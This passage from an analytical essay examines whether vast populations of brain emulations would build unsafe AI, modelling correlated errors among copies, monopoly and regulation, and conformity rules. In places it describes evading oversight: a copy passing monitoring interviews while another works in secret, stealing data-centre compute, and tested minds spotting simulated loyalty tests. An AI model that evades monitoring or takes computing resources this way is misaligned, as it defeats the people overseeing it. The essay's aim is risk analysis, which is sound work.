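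Salamon thought this law would stop applying to uploads, because they would speed up along with their computers. If chips become ten times faster, an AI program does ten times as much in the time a human supervisor takes to think one thought. An emulated supervisor on the same chips also thinks ten times faster, so the program does no more per thought than before.

Hanson's wage argument somewhat supports extending her point from supervision to cost. If an emulation always earns just enough to run itself, cheaper chips lower its pay as well as its expenses, so its savings from a subjective day's work would buy about as much computing as before.

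But better software could also lower the minimum IQ in the joke, and speeding up the supervisor wouldn't prevent that. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress currently cuts the computing needed for a given ability tenfold a year, while chip performance per dollar improves by only 49%. Emulations would also publish tools and discoveries that less capable emulations could use. So the law might slow down for emulations, but I see little reason to expect it to stop.

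### Rented and stolen computers

A secret AI project run by emulations would need no offices and could rent computers under an ordinary business name. A billion emulations would already be using so much computing that one more group of busy machines might not stand out.

The project could also steal what it needed. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the risk from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners of computing power can enforce their property rights, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal.

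Theft would also make poverty less of a barrier to building AI. An emulation with no savings could do a large training run by breaking into a data centre. It could also steal an AI engineer's saved state and run copies without the engineer's consent. At first, only emulations skilled enough to break in could do this, but one of them could sell or share the method.

Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If so, they think making the technology open would make it safer. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They lean towards the first possibility and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software.

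They also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations. They see a larger starting population as a possible advantage, whereas the unilateralist's curse makes it a source of risk. Both could be right, because a larger population makes it harder for one group to dominate but also makes it more likely that some member will do something reckless.

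### Monopoly or open access

The most direct way to limit the number of builders is to let only one organisation run emulations, or to regulate them heavily. A monopoly could choose whom to scan, refuse to copy anyone reckless, and control what its emulations do with their computers. Screening might matter most at the beginning, because early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers could be unusually willing to take risks.

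A monopoly could also use its lead to work on safety. In Salamon and Shulman's example, a four-year lead becomes four thousand subjective years. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought emulation would extend the leader's advantage and might let it develop AI with little interference from others.

The group could spend centuries of its four thousand subjective years on mathematics or on checking a design for mistakes. But if each important experiment took 100 days, it could run only 14 in sequence in four calendar years. With enough hardware it could run more at the same time, but it could not use the results of one to design another. The subjective years would therefore be much less useful if making AI safe depends on learning from a long series of large experiments.

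The lead might also be shorter. If it were only six months, like the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability, a thousandfold speed-up would give the emulations five hundred subjective years but leave time for only one 100-day experiment. The lead would end early if a rival stole the emulations and had enough hardware to run them. Insecure computers would therefore make a monopoly harder to keep, although on Eckersley and Sandberg's argument they would also strengthen the case for one by making open access more dangerous.

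Regulation could instead allow many people to run emulations while restricting what they build. Barnett describes a system for today's AI in which governments ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. Governments would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible below the limit. He thinks controlling computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough for dangerous training.

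Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He warns that this monitoring would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Emulations would cause a similar problem, since an engineer could pass every interview while a copy worked in secret.

Limiting the number of copies might have the unwanted effect of raising wages. Hanson's argument depends on employers being free to make more copies whenever wages rise above running costs. If the law allowed only a million emulations, each might earn far more than it needed and have money left for a private AI project. There would be fewer emulations, but a larger share of them could afford to build AI.

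The main drawback of a monopoly is the power it would give its holder. An organisation that controlled all emulations could replace most human workers and out-think any opponent, and nobody else would have emulations to help them resist. Salamon mentioned that "Big Brother" could restore people from saved states to keep their goals as he wanted them. She also suggested making emulations more predictable by testing each one repeatedly from the same starting point and then placing it in a tightly controlled role. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate.

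Salamon listed totalitarianism among the stable states the world could end up in, along with human extinction and a controlled or uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence. A monopoly might make permanent tyranny more likely. It might also make unsafe AI less likely, because only one organisation would be deciding whether to build it. But that organisation could still build unsafe AI by mistake, and safety would depend on its judgement alone.

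## Whether copies of one person count as separate deciders

A billion copies of one cautious engineer would share her temperament, training and beliefs. If the evidence about a dangerous AI design misled one of them, it would probably mislead many of the others. The model in which it is nearly certain that someone among enough minds builds the AI by mistake assumes that their errors are independent. It therefore overstates the risk from copies, by an amount that depends on how alike they stay.

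### Shared and private errors

A standard way to model correlated errors, set out in *A Statistical Model with Qualitative Input* (2017), splits each one into a shared part and a private part. For copy number i in a clan,

error = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·ηᵢ

Z is the same for the whole clan and might reflect the engineer's lifelong optimism about technology. ηᵢ is specific to one copy and might reflect what she read that morning. Both follow the same normal distribution as the errors in the earlier model, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors. The square roots keep the typical size of the total error at 1, so each copy alone is as likely to go wrong as before.

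As before, a copy builds if her error is larger than −V*. Since Z is the same for everyone in the clan, the copy most likely to build is the one with the largest private error. That error is typically about 3.2 among a thousand copies, 4.9 among a million and 6.1 among a billion. Correlation multiplies it by √(1−ρ), which makes it smaller, but it still grows with the size of the clan.

Suppose V* is −3, the clan has a billion copies and ρ is 0.9. The private error of the most optimistic copy contributes about 0.32 × 6.1, or 1.9. The shared error has to contribute the remaining 1.1, which happens if Z is above about 1.13, and the chance of that is 13%. One person alone would make the same mistake 0.13% of the time.

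The table repeats this calculation for other correlations. The third column gives the number of independent people who would pose the same risk as the clan. The last column covers the case where the same billion copies are split among a thousand clans whose errors are independent.

| Correlation within a clan (ρ) | Chance that at least one copy builds: one clan of a billion | Equivalent number of independent people | Chance that at least one copy builds: a thousand clans of a million |
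|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 1 billion | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 2,500 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 100 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.8% | 6 | 99.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.25% | 2 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 1 | 74% |

Even a correlation of 0.5 between copies hardly reduces the risk that someone builds unsafe AI. Similarity makes a single clan safe only when its copies are almost completely alike. Even then, each of a thousand clans could make a shared mistake, and the risk stays at 74% or higher no matter how alike the copies are.

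Similarity also reduces the risk less when the act is worse. If V* is −5, a clan with a correlation of 0.9 would pose the same risk as about 2,100 independent people instead of 100.

Still, copies could be safer than the people they replace. In the earlier example, 10,000 capable humans had a 0.3% chance of producing a mistaken build when V* was −5. For a thousand clans of a million copies each, the chance would be 0.03% if copies of the same person always decided alike. It would be the same 0.3% if ρ were 0.99, and 13% if ρ were 0.9. The comparison slightly overstates the humans' risk because it wrongly assumes that their errors are independent.

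Assuming normal errors may also understate the risk from copies. Among a billion copies, a few might suffer a corrupted file or a mental breakdown, which would give the private errors fatter tails. With exponential tails, the 0.8% in the table becomes about 6%. With the power-law tails used earlier, the largest private error among a billion copies would typically be about 67 even at a correlation of 0.99, so somebody would almost certainly build.

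### When a whole clan is wrong

Correlation does not change the average number of copies who misjudge the build, which is always 1.35 million out of a billion in the example, but it does change how they bunch together. If errors are independent, roughly 1.35 million copies favour building every time. If ρ is 1, there is a 99.87% chance that no copy does and a 0.13% chance that all billion do. If ρ is 0.99, a clan with any mistaken copies has about 166 million of them on average.

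Something similar happens with AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of language models on judging a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and found that three copies of one model were all wrong at once far more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

A mistaken clan would be dangerous because its members could pool their computing power to train models far beyond the means of any one of them, and none would see a reason to object. A lone dissenter in a cautious clan would probably be too poor to build anything, and the other copies might report her. So a high correlation between copies' judgments makes it less likely that anyone wants to build, but more likely that those who want to will succeed.

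### How alike copies would stay

Saved states could keep copies very similar. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will be able to afford a backup at least every five subjective minutes. Hanson expects temporary copies to do most of the work. They would split off at the start of a workday and end or retire before it is over, so they would never be more than a day from a common starting point. If they also received the same inputs and the software were deterministic, they would make the same decision and ρ would be 1.

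Real copies would not receive the same inputs, and human judgement varies even over short periods. In the guessing competitions that van Dolder and van den Assem analysed, two guesses by the same person had a correlation above 0.8 if entered at the same time and about 0.5 if entered several weeks apart. Some of the variation at one sitting may have been deliberate, because players could enter up to five guesses at once and had a reason to spread them out. After removing the effects of learning, the researchers estimated that lasting personal bias contributed about twice as much variance as random noise. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67, which would give the clan of a billion a 73% chance of producing a builder.

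Other judgements vary by similar amounts. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* studied people matching unfamiliar faces. Each person's answers in two rounds correlated at 0.75 on average, or 0.68 when the rounds were further apart.

Emulations could go through these changes quickly, since five subjective weeks take 50 minutes at a thousandfold speed-up. Two copies might differ more from each other than a person does from her earlier self, because both copies change. If a person's judgement drifts at random until its correlation with her original judgement is 0.5, the judgements of two copies that drift separately for the same subjective time would have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other.

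Attitudes to risk also change over time. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people and found that the correlation between earlier and later measurements falls substantially as the time between them grows. In tests where people choose between gambles, only about 25% of the variation between people was reliable, compared with 61% when people described their own willingness to take risks. Much of the remaining variation may come from crude tests, which are poor evidence of how consistently someone would judge a grave decision.

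Expertise might make copies more consistent. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, each person's answers varied so little that averaging them no longer improved accuracy. An engineer who has studied AI designs for decades might likewise reach the same verdict each time, although estimating the number of asterisks is a much simpler task with quick feedback.

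### What copies of AI models show

Copies of a language model, like copies of an emulated mind, start from exactly the same state. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so averaging thirty such answers was about as good as averaging 1.1 independent ones. In a forecasting experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.679, and ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

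These small numbers apply to averages, so they could make the risk seem lower than it is. In the example with V* at −3, a billion copies with a correlation of 0.906 would count as about 1.1 deciders if they voted, but as about 90 if any one of them could act alone.

Discussion between copies could reduce that difference. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model debate for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared did not change. Bringing the most optimistic copy closer to the others still helps prevent a unilateral build, even if they all remain somewhat wrong.

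Copies given different tasks would diverge, partly because they would see different evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a language model write many reports on the same document and then combined them as if each were independent evidence. The resulting range of estimates contained the truth 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because treating the reports as independent made the range far too narrow. Spreading the reports over 16 independent sources fixed this. Similarly, copies that all relied on one safety report would share its mistakes, and they would share fewer mistakes if they ran their own experiments.

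A majority vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. A clan with varied experience would therefore vote more wisely than one whose members had all read the same things, but it would also be more likely to contain a member who builds unsafe AI on her own. *The Age of Em* predicts that newly copied teams would quickly develop distinct cultures, which would increase the variety even among copies doing the same job.

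A clan could try to limit this value drift, but other people could use saved states to exploit the variation. If an engineer refused to work on a dangerous project, her employer could restart her a million times, describe the project a little differently each time, and keep the one copy that agreed, even if all the others refused.

### How many clans there would be

Hanson's figure of about 1,000 originals refers to the clans that would earn most of the wages. In an earlier blog post, *The Future of Inequality*, he estimated that a few hundred originals would supply most emulations and that probably no clan would make up more than a third of the total. He also expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate many product markets.

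If the copies within each of 300 clans always decided alike, the chance of a mistaken build in the example would fall from 74% to 33%. If only ten clans could do AI research, it would be 1.3%. Both are best-case figures because they assume perfect correlation within each clan.

But the forecasts describe where most of the wages and copies would be, and a clan with few copies can add as much independent judgement as one with many. Suppose a million other people paid to have themselves scanned and made one copy each. They would make up 0.1% of a population of a billion but add a million separate deciders, about 1,350 of whom would mistakenly favour building the AI. Most of them might lack the skills or computing power to act, but people who could afford a scan might also be able to afford to hire help.

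Hanson's figures depend on his assumptions about competition, and in his book he also considers a variation with many more viable clans. If scanning a brain became as cheap as copying one, vanity and fear of death could lead people to create far more clans than the labour market needs.

### Errors that clans have in common

Different clans would also make some of the same mistakes. They might all have read the same flawed research, or the problem might be hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* found that each model's overall accuracy and the difficulty of reading particular teammates were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent.

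In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, answers from different models still had a correlation of 0.591. If emulations followed the same pattern, with that correlation between clans and 0.906 within them, a thousand clans of a million copies would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one builder in the example. If the clans were independent, at least one builder would be close to certain. Choosing more capable people to emulate might increase the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share substantially more of their errors, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of people.

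In these calculations, the shared errors are as likely to discourage building as to encourage it, but who gets scanned could bias them in one direction. Suppose the thousand originals all overestimate the value of building by half the size of a typical error. Even if each person's copies always decided alike, the chance of a mistaken build would rise from 74% to 99.8%. If the originals all underestimated the value by the same amount, the chance would fall to 21%.

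If the first volunteers for destructive scanning are unusually tolerant of risk, their temperament could remain common long after scanning becomes safe, because they would have a head start in building large clans of copies. *The Age of Em* predicts that later scans will favour young people, who learn more easily. Researchers experimenting on altered copies would also need volunteers willing to let many damaged versions of themselves run, which might exclude the most cautious people.

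There is a little evidence about who likes the idea of uploading. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 adults about a fictional scientist who uploads his mind, after which his body falls limp. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, approved of him more. Psychopathy did not predict approval, although the researchers had expected it to. Approving of a character in a story doesn't show that someone would volunteer for a fatal operation.

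Employers would also help choose which people get copied. In a critique of Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans. Obedient workers might be less likely to start a secret AI project, but more likely to build one when told to. In that case, the employer would count as one decider, however many copies worked for it. Hanson himself expects emulations to be more conscientious and agreeable than people today, but also as elite as billionaires and heads of state, who may be less willing to follow orders.

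A more hopeful reply is that people who are enthusiastic about uploading today also tend to worry about dangerous AI. If they volunteer first, the early clans could be willing to risk their own lives but not everyone else's, and so still be cautious about building AI.

Even if many people who worry about AI like the idea of uploading, most people who like the idea may not worry about AI. Today's enthusiasts may also differ from the eventual volunteers, because once a scan offers the chance to found a clan of millions, it will attract ambitious people who have never thought about AI safety. Scanning the preserved brains of dead people would avoid the need for volunteers willing to die, but people who pay to have their brains preserved are an unusual group too.

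## Whether emulations that understand the problem would hold back

The calculations so far assume that an emulation builds as soon as its own estimate favours building. But an emulation that understood the unilateralist's curse might treat the others' restraint as evidence that building is unsafe.

Bostrom and colleagues turn this thought into a rule, the principle of conformity. When many agents who care about the common good can each act alone, each should become less willing to act, enough that the group no longer acts too often. The principle also applies when any one agent can block a project, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. In that case the most pessimistic agent decides, so each agent should be slower to object.

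Agents can follow the principle by pooling their evidence before they judge, by correcting their own estimates for the curse, or by leaving the decision to the group whatever they privately believe. Pooling evidence is the most obvious remedy, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that agents may not know who the others are, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. Sharing evidence can also create risk, because an emulation that asked its colleagues about a dangerous AI design would give each of them the means to build it.

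### Correcting for being the most optimistic

Experienced bidders deal with the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. They ask what it would be worth if their bid were the highest, since otherwise the bid makes no difference. A potential builder can reason the same way. Its decision matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise somebody else will build the AI anyway. If everyone else does hold back, its estimate of the AI's value is probably the highest in the group and probably too high.

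Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for when the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero, and both the values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on one above about 1. An agent with an estimate of 0.54 would, on that evidence alone, expect a true value of 0.27, because on average half of any estimate is error. Once it assumes that the other agent's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value drops to zero.

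For a billion agents, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6.1, which would work very well if everyone used it. The largest error among a billion agents is nearly always close to 6, so somebody would cross the threshold if the project were clearly good, but almost certainly nobody would if it were clearly bad. At a V* of −1, the chance of a mistaken build would be below 1 in 1,000, whereas without the threshold a mistaken build would be nearly certain.

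But the agents have to know how their errors are distributed. Suppose they set the threshold at 6.1 because they believe their errors are normally distributed. If the errors had the exponential tails described earlier, more than 20,000 of the billion would still build at a V* of −1. With the power-law tails, nearly 600,000 would. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that humans could apply this method reliably even in simpler cases, because people have limited ability to calculate and the value of a real project is seldom given as a single number.

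Copies might find it easier to agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree if they all know each other's conclusions and know that they are all rational. Bostrom and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that humans start from the same beliefs. Unlike members of different clans, two fresh copies of one emulation would start from exactly the same beliefs, though they might not be rational.

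### Why copies could keep to a cautious rule

A cautious rule is more likely to last if nobody has a reason to break it. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers agents who have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. A strategy gives the probability of holding back after each possible observation. Because the agents are identical, they all arrive at the same strategy. Armstrong proves that the best strategy they could all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the expected outcome if it alone changes strategy.

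The proof relies on the expected outcome being linear in any one agent's probabilities, so if a large change by one agent helps, a small one in the same direction helps too. Because the agents are also interchangeable, one agent's change helps only if a tiny change in the same direction by everybody would help. If the shared strategy is already the best one, no such change exists.

Copies fit these assumptions better than any group of humans could. They start with the same preferences and would react to a given piece of evidence in the same way. The proof still applies if their errors are correlated, because it doesn't require independent evidence. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version and gives software copies as one reason to expect shared strategies. Its result still holds approximately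 if the agents' preferences differ slightly, as they might after a little value drift. It also covers agents who will do different jobs, provided they choose their plans before they know which job they will get. An engineer could do this before being copied, by deciding what any copy should do if it came across a workable design for a dangerous AI.

The theorem applies less well to copies as their aims diverge, and it never applied well between clans that want different things. Copies can also usually communicate, which gives them better options than the theorem allows for. Armstrong notes that agents would probably do better if someone could assign them different roles.

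The best shared strategy has another weakness when it involves chance, as it did in 36% to 60% of cases in Emmons and colleagues' experiments with randomly generated games. They give the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis can't coordinate, their best shared strategy is for each to toss a coin, which serves 1.5 groups on average. If one taxi always drives home instead, the average stays at 1.5, but if both do, it drops to 1. Likewise, thousands of copies becoming a little bolder at once could be disastrous, even though a single copy doing so might do no harm.

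### What rational builders would do

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works out such a strategy for agents who each decide whether to go ahead with a risky project. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent gets an independent impression of it that is right 75% of the time. The agents can't communicate, and they consider carrying out a harmful project as bad as missing a good one.

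Suppose there are 15 agents, and each plans to go ahead with a project if its own impression of it is favourable. An agent with a favourable impression should reason that its choice matters only if the other 14 all hold back, which would mean their impressions were all unfavourable. With 14 impressions against one, the odds that the project is good are about 1 in 1.6 million, so the agent should hold back. It is therefore not an equilibrium for every agent to act on its own impression.

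Always holding back is not an equilibrium either. If the other 14 would hold back whatever they thought, the agent would learn nothing from their inaction. It would have only its own impression, which is 75% reliable, and should act if that impression is favourable. In the symmetric equilibrium, an agent with a favourable impression acts with a probability of about 15%. At that rate, the others' inaction is just enough evidence against acting to cancel out the favourable impression.

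The table compares this with other ways of deciding. The figures are calculated from the post's assumptions, including that the agents' errors are independent.

| How the agents decide | Chance that a bad project goes ahead: 15 agents | The same: a billion agents | Chance of missing a good project: a billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own impression | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
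| Each follows the rational mixed strategy | 43% | 42% | 19% |
| One agent decides for everybody | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

If the members of a large group understand the curse, a bad project doesn't become inevitable, but the group still makes mistakes more often than one agent deciding for everybody. Averaged over good and bad projects, the group is wrong 31% of the time and the lone agent 25%.

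Rational agents would be more careful if they thought a mistake would be especially harmful. If they wanted to be 70% sure before acting, the 42% would fall to 12%. If they wanted to be more than 75% sure, nobody would act on a single impression, however many agents there were. I find this the most encouraging result in the model, because an emulation that cared about the common good should want to be far more than 75% sure before it risked a catastrophe. But an emulation that had spent subjective decades on its design might feel that sure.

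The mixed strategy also requires everyone to know how many others could act, and emulations that experiment in private would be very hard to count. With a billion agents, each one with a favourable impression should go ahead with a probability of only about two in a billion. If they mistakenly thought there were only 100 million, each would be ten times as likely to act, and the chance of a bad project going ahead would rise from 42% to 99.6%.

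### Leaving the decision to the group

An agent can also keep its own opinion and let others decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any agreed way of choosing who decides would remove the curse. In one of their examples, only the tallest agent may act. This would stop the most optimistic agent from deciding for everyone, although nobody would accept the rule and it offers no protection if the tallest agent has poor judgement.

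They also suggest more realistic rules. Agents could defer to existing laws and customs, as long as these actually prevent unilateral action. Where no such laws or customs exist, agents could create a procedure. For example, in 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the research.

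Agents could also hold a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate and ignores extreme ones. If they can't vote, each can imagine a vote and act only if it thinks most of the others would approve. This helps even if the agents guess badly, so long as the most enthusiastic ones realise that they are unusually enthusiastic.

The case for majority voting is less secure when voters think strategically. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) shows that voting honestly, for whatever one privately believes, can be irrational even when all voters want the same outcome. But McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, proves that when honest voting would make a group reliable, rational voters with shared aims also have an equilibrium that makes it reliable. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in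 *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, study when this result still holds if voters' information is correlated, as copies' would be.

Emulations would also have to settle who gets a vote. If every copy had one, a clan that wanted to build the AI could make more copies before the vote. Giving each clan one vote would prevent this, but a clan of a billion might not accept the same influence as a clan of one. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar problem with limiting the vote to those able to act, because people who thought a technology was a bad idea may never have learned to use it, so the electorate would lean towards those in favour. They also see a moral case for including everybody the decision affects, which for unsafe AI would mean humans as well as emulations.

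### Whether people reason this way

Economists have tested this kind of reasoning with experimental juries. If a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict, which suggests the defendant is guilty. A rational juror may therefore vote to convict despite private evidence of innocence. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, an account of the theory for general readers, explains that a larger jury could for this reason be more likely to convict an innocent person.

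Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six people an equivalent problem. Under the unanimity rule, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed the other way, roughly as the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found similar behaviour when they didn't tell participants how reliable the evidence was, which is closer to real life. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries than earlier work and also found strategic voting, but generally less than the theory predicts.

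Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) found that between 50% and 80% of participants failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Most of those who failed did so because they had trouble drawing conclusions from a hypothetical event, such as "suppose my vote turns out to be decisive". A working version of the study, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), reported that practice and hints did not fix the problem. In his dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many people managed several variations of the jury game but largely failed at another, perhaps because it required them to interpret a counterintuitive strategy.

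Professionals with money at stake seem to do better. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) examines US government auctions of offshore oil and gas leases from 1954 to 1970. Each company had its own noisy estimate of how much oil and gas a site held. The companies were aware of the winner's curse, and their bids were largely consistent with rational bidding.

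Oil companies could learn from losses in earlier auctions, but someone who builds unsafe AI by mistake might not get a second try. And if even 1% of a billion emulations failed to allow for the curse, ten million would still be acting on their first impressions, so a good understanding on average is not very reassuring.

### Asking copies what they would do

Unlike a person, an emulation deciding whether to build an AI could start copies of several hundred respected engineers from their saved states, show them the design and ask whether they would go ahead. It could then actually hold the vote that Bostrom and colleagues ask agents to imagine, and it would face a real event instead of the hypothetical one that confused Esponda and Vespa's participants. If the emulation deleted the copies afterwards, it could consult them without spreading a dangerous idea, though the engineers might object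 to both the deletion and the use of their minds.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses what happens when one player can pay to find out what another will do. In the main example, Alice could let a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. An honest AI would make $50,000 for Alice and the company to share, but a dishonest one could take everything, so she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before deciding, then in one equilibrium she does this five times out of six, and the company programs its AI to cheat only 7% of the time. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off and the company $25,000.

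This assumes that the AI can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't react if it does. A copied engineer who woke up to a stranger's questions about a secret AI project would probably guess that they were in one. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which simulation leaves both players worse off, for instance when they can cooperate only if the simulated player has some privacy. With emulations, a reckless builder could also use the same technique to learn which colleagues would report it.

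### Mavericks and powerful groups

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle of conformity might have done more harm than good if everyone in history had followed it. In an earlier version of their paper, they call it embarrassing for their argument that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds examples including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that habit, loyalty and punishment already put strong pressure on people to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

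Bostrom and colleagues reply that the historical record may be misleading, because people remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Humanity may also have been lucky, even across thousands of successes, because they could all have depended on a single bet that science and innovation would turn out well. Or the curse may have helped by offsetting people's excessive deference to authority. If that deference persists, removing only the curse could make matters worse.

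The historical objection carries less weight for unsafe AI than for science in general. Even the forum post accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, although it describes well-meaning people acting alone as at most a minor danger there. Armstrong points out that society often benefits from individual overconfidence because later checks catch the mistakes. In his example, a chemist should put forward a promising malaria drug despite signs of side effects, because years of testing will follow. He names future AI as a case without such checks.

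Another objection is that the principle helps groups that are already powerful. In the earlier version, Bostrom and colleagues describe a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could destroy by pulling out. Everyone else is safer if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. The same would be true of a group of emulations building a dangerous AI in secret. If a member who wanted to expose the project deferred to a group vote, the principle would protect the project.

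They reply that it matters who votes. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that doing so would be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway, and a vote that included the American public might have supported him. A whistleblower in a secret AI project could likewise appeal to everyone the AI might harm.

### Those who ignore the norm

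Bostrom and colleagues define success by what would happen if everybody followed the principle, but they also give an example where somebody doesn't. Five nations can each carry out a project that would alter the world's climate, and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding it from the vote might be fairer and could give nations a reason to cooperate, but exclusion wouldn't prevent the fifth nation from carrying out the project.

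With billions of potential builders, even a tiny minority could be a large number. At a V* of −5, nearly 300 of a billion emulations would build by mistake if they all acted on their own estimates. If 99.9% of the billion followed the norm and never built, there would still be a 25% chance that at least one of the other million would build. The chance would fall to 0.03% only if all but a thousand complied.

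These figures apply only if the holdouts judge as well as everyone else, but people who reject a norm of caution are probably more confident than average. If the million holdouts overestimated the value of building by one typical error, about 32 of them would build.

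## Whether loyalty within a copy clan would restrain its members

A norm of caution fails if even a few of a billion emulations ignore it. Copy clans might restrain those few themselves, because a clan can choose which version of a person to copy and can replace members who change. In the superorganisms Shulman describes, members would accept deletion for the good of the group, which is a far greater sacrifice than giving up a private AI project.

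### How a clan could make its members loyal

Shulman describes a process that starts with a saved state. Suppose a clan of engineers wants a workforce that will never build dangerous AI without permission. It picks a snapshot of its engineer from a time when she seemed devoted to the clan and starts many test copies from it. It gives the copies psychological tests, looks directly at how their software behaves, and puts them in staged situations, such as coming across a workable AI design and an unguarded data centre. If any copy tries to use them, the clan rejects the snapshot and tries another.

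The clan then starts as many working copies as it needs from the snapshot that passed. They all begin with the tested motives, but experience would gradually change those motives. So each copy works for a limited time, then the clan deletes it and starts a new one from the same snapshot. No copy's motives can drift for longer than one working period, even if the clan lasts for centuries.

Tests can show only that betrayal is rare. If a clan runs a million test copies and none betrays it, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. Among a billion working copies, that would still allow up to 3,000 traitors. To bring that number below one, the clan would have to test about three billion copies.

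The tests also have to be as tempting as real opportunities to be disloyal. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will agree to enter simulations that they can't distinguish from reality at the time. An emulation in any unusual situation would then suspect a test and be especially careful to behave loyally. This could stop an emulation that stumbled on a chance to build a dangerous AI, but perhaps not one whose ordinary research led to such a chance in small steps.

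Few people today would agree to be deleted at the end of the working day, but Shulman thinks some emulations would, partly because people disagree about what survival means. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and makes a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey didn't cover copies that exist side by side. But someone with a broad view of survival might think that being deleted and replaced with a copy from the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. Others might regard deletion as death and still accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

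Even a selfish person would have a reason to make her copies loyal to each other. If she creates two copies and cares about both equally, she will want each to care about the other, and she can encourage this through training.

Loyalty could still fade. A copy that gives something up to help another remembers the sacrifice but never experiences the benefit, so ordinary learning might make it less generous. A copy that lives for only a day has little time to learn this.

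### Why competition might favour loyal clans

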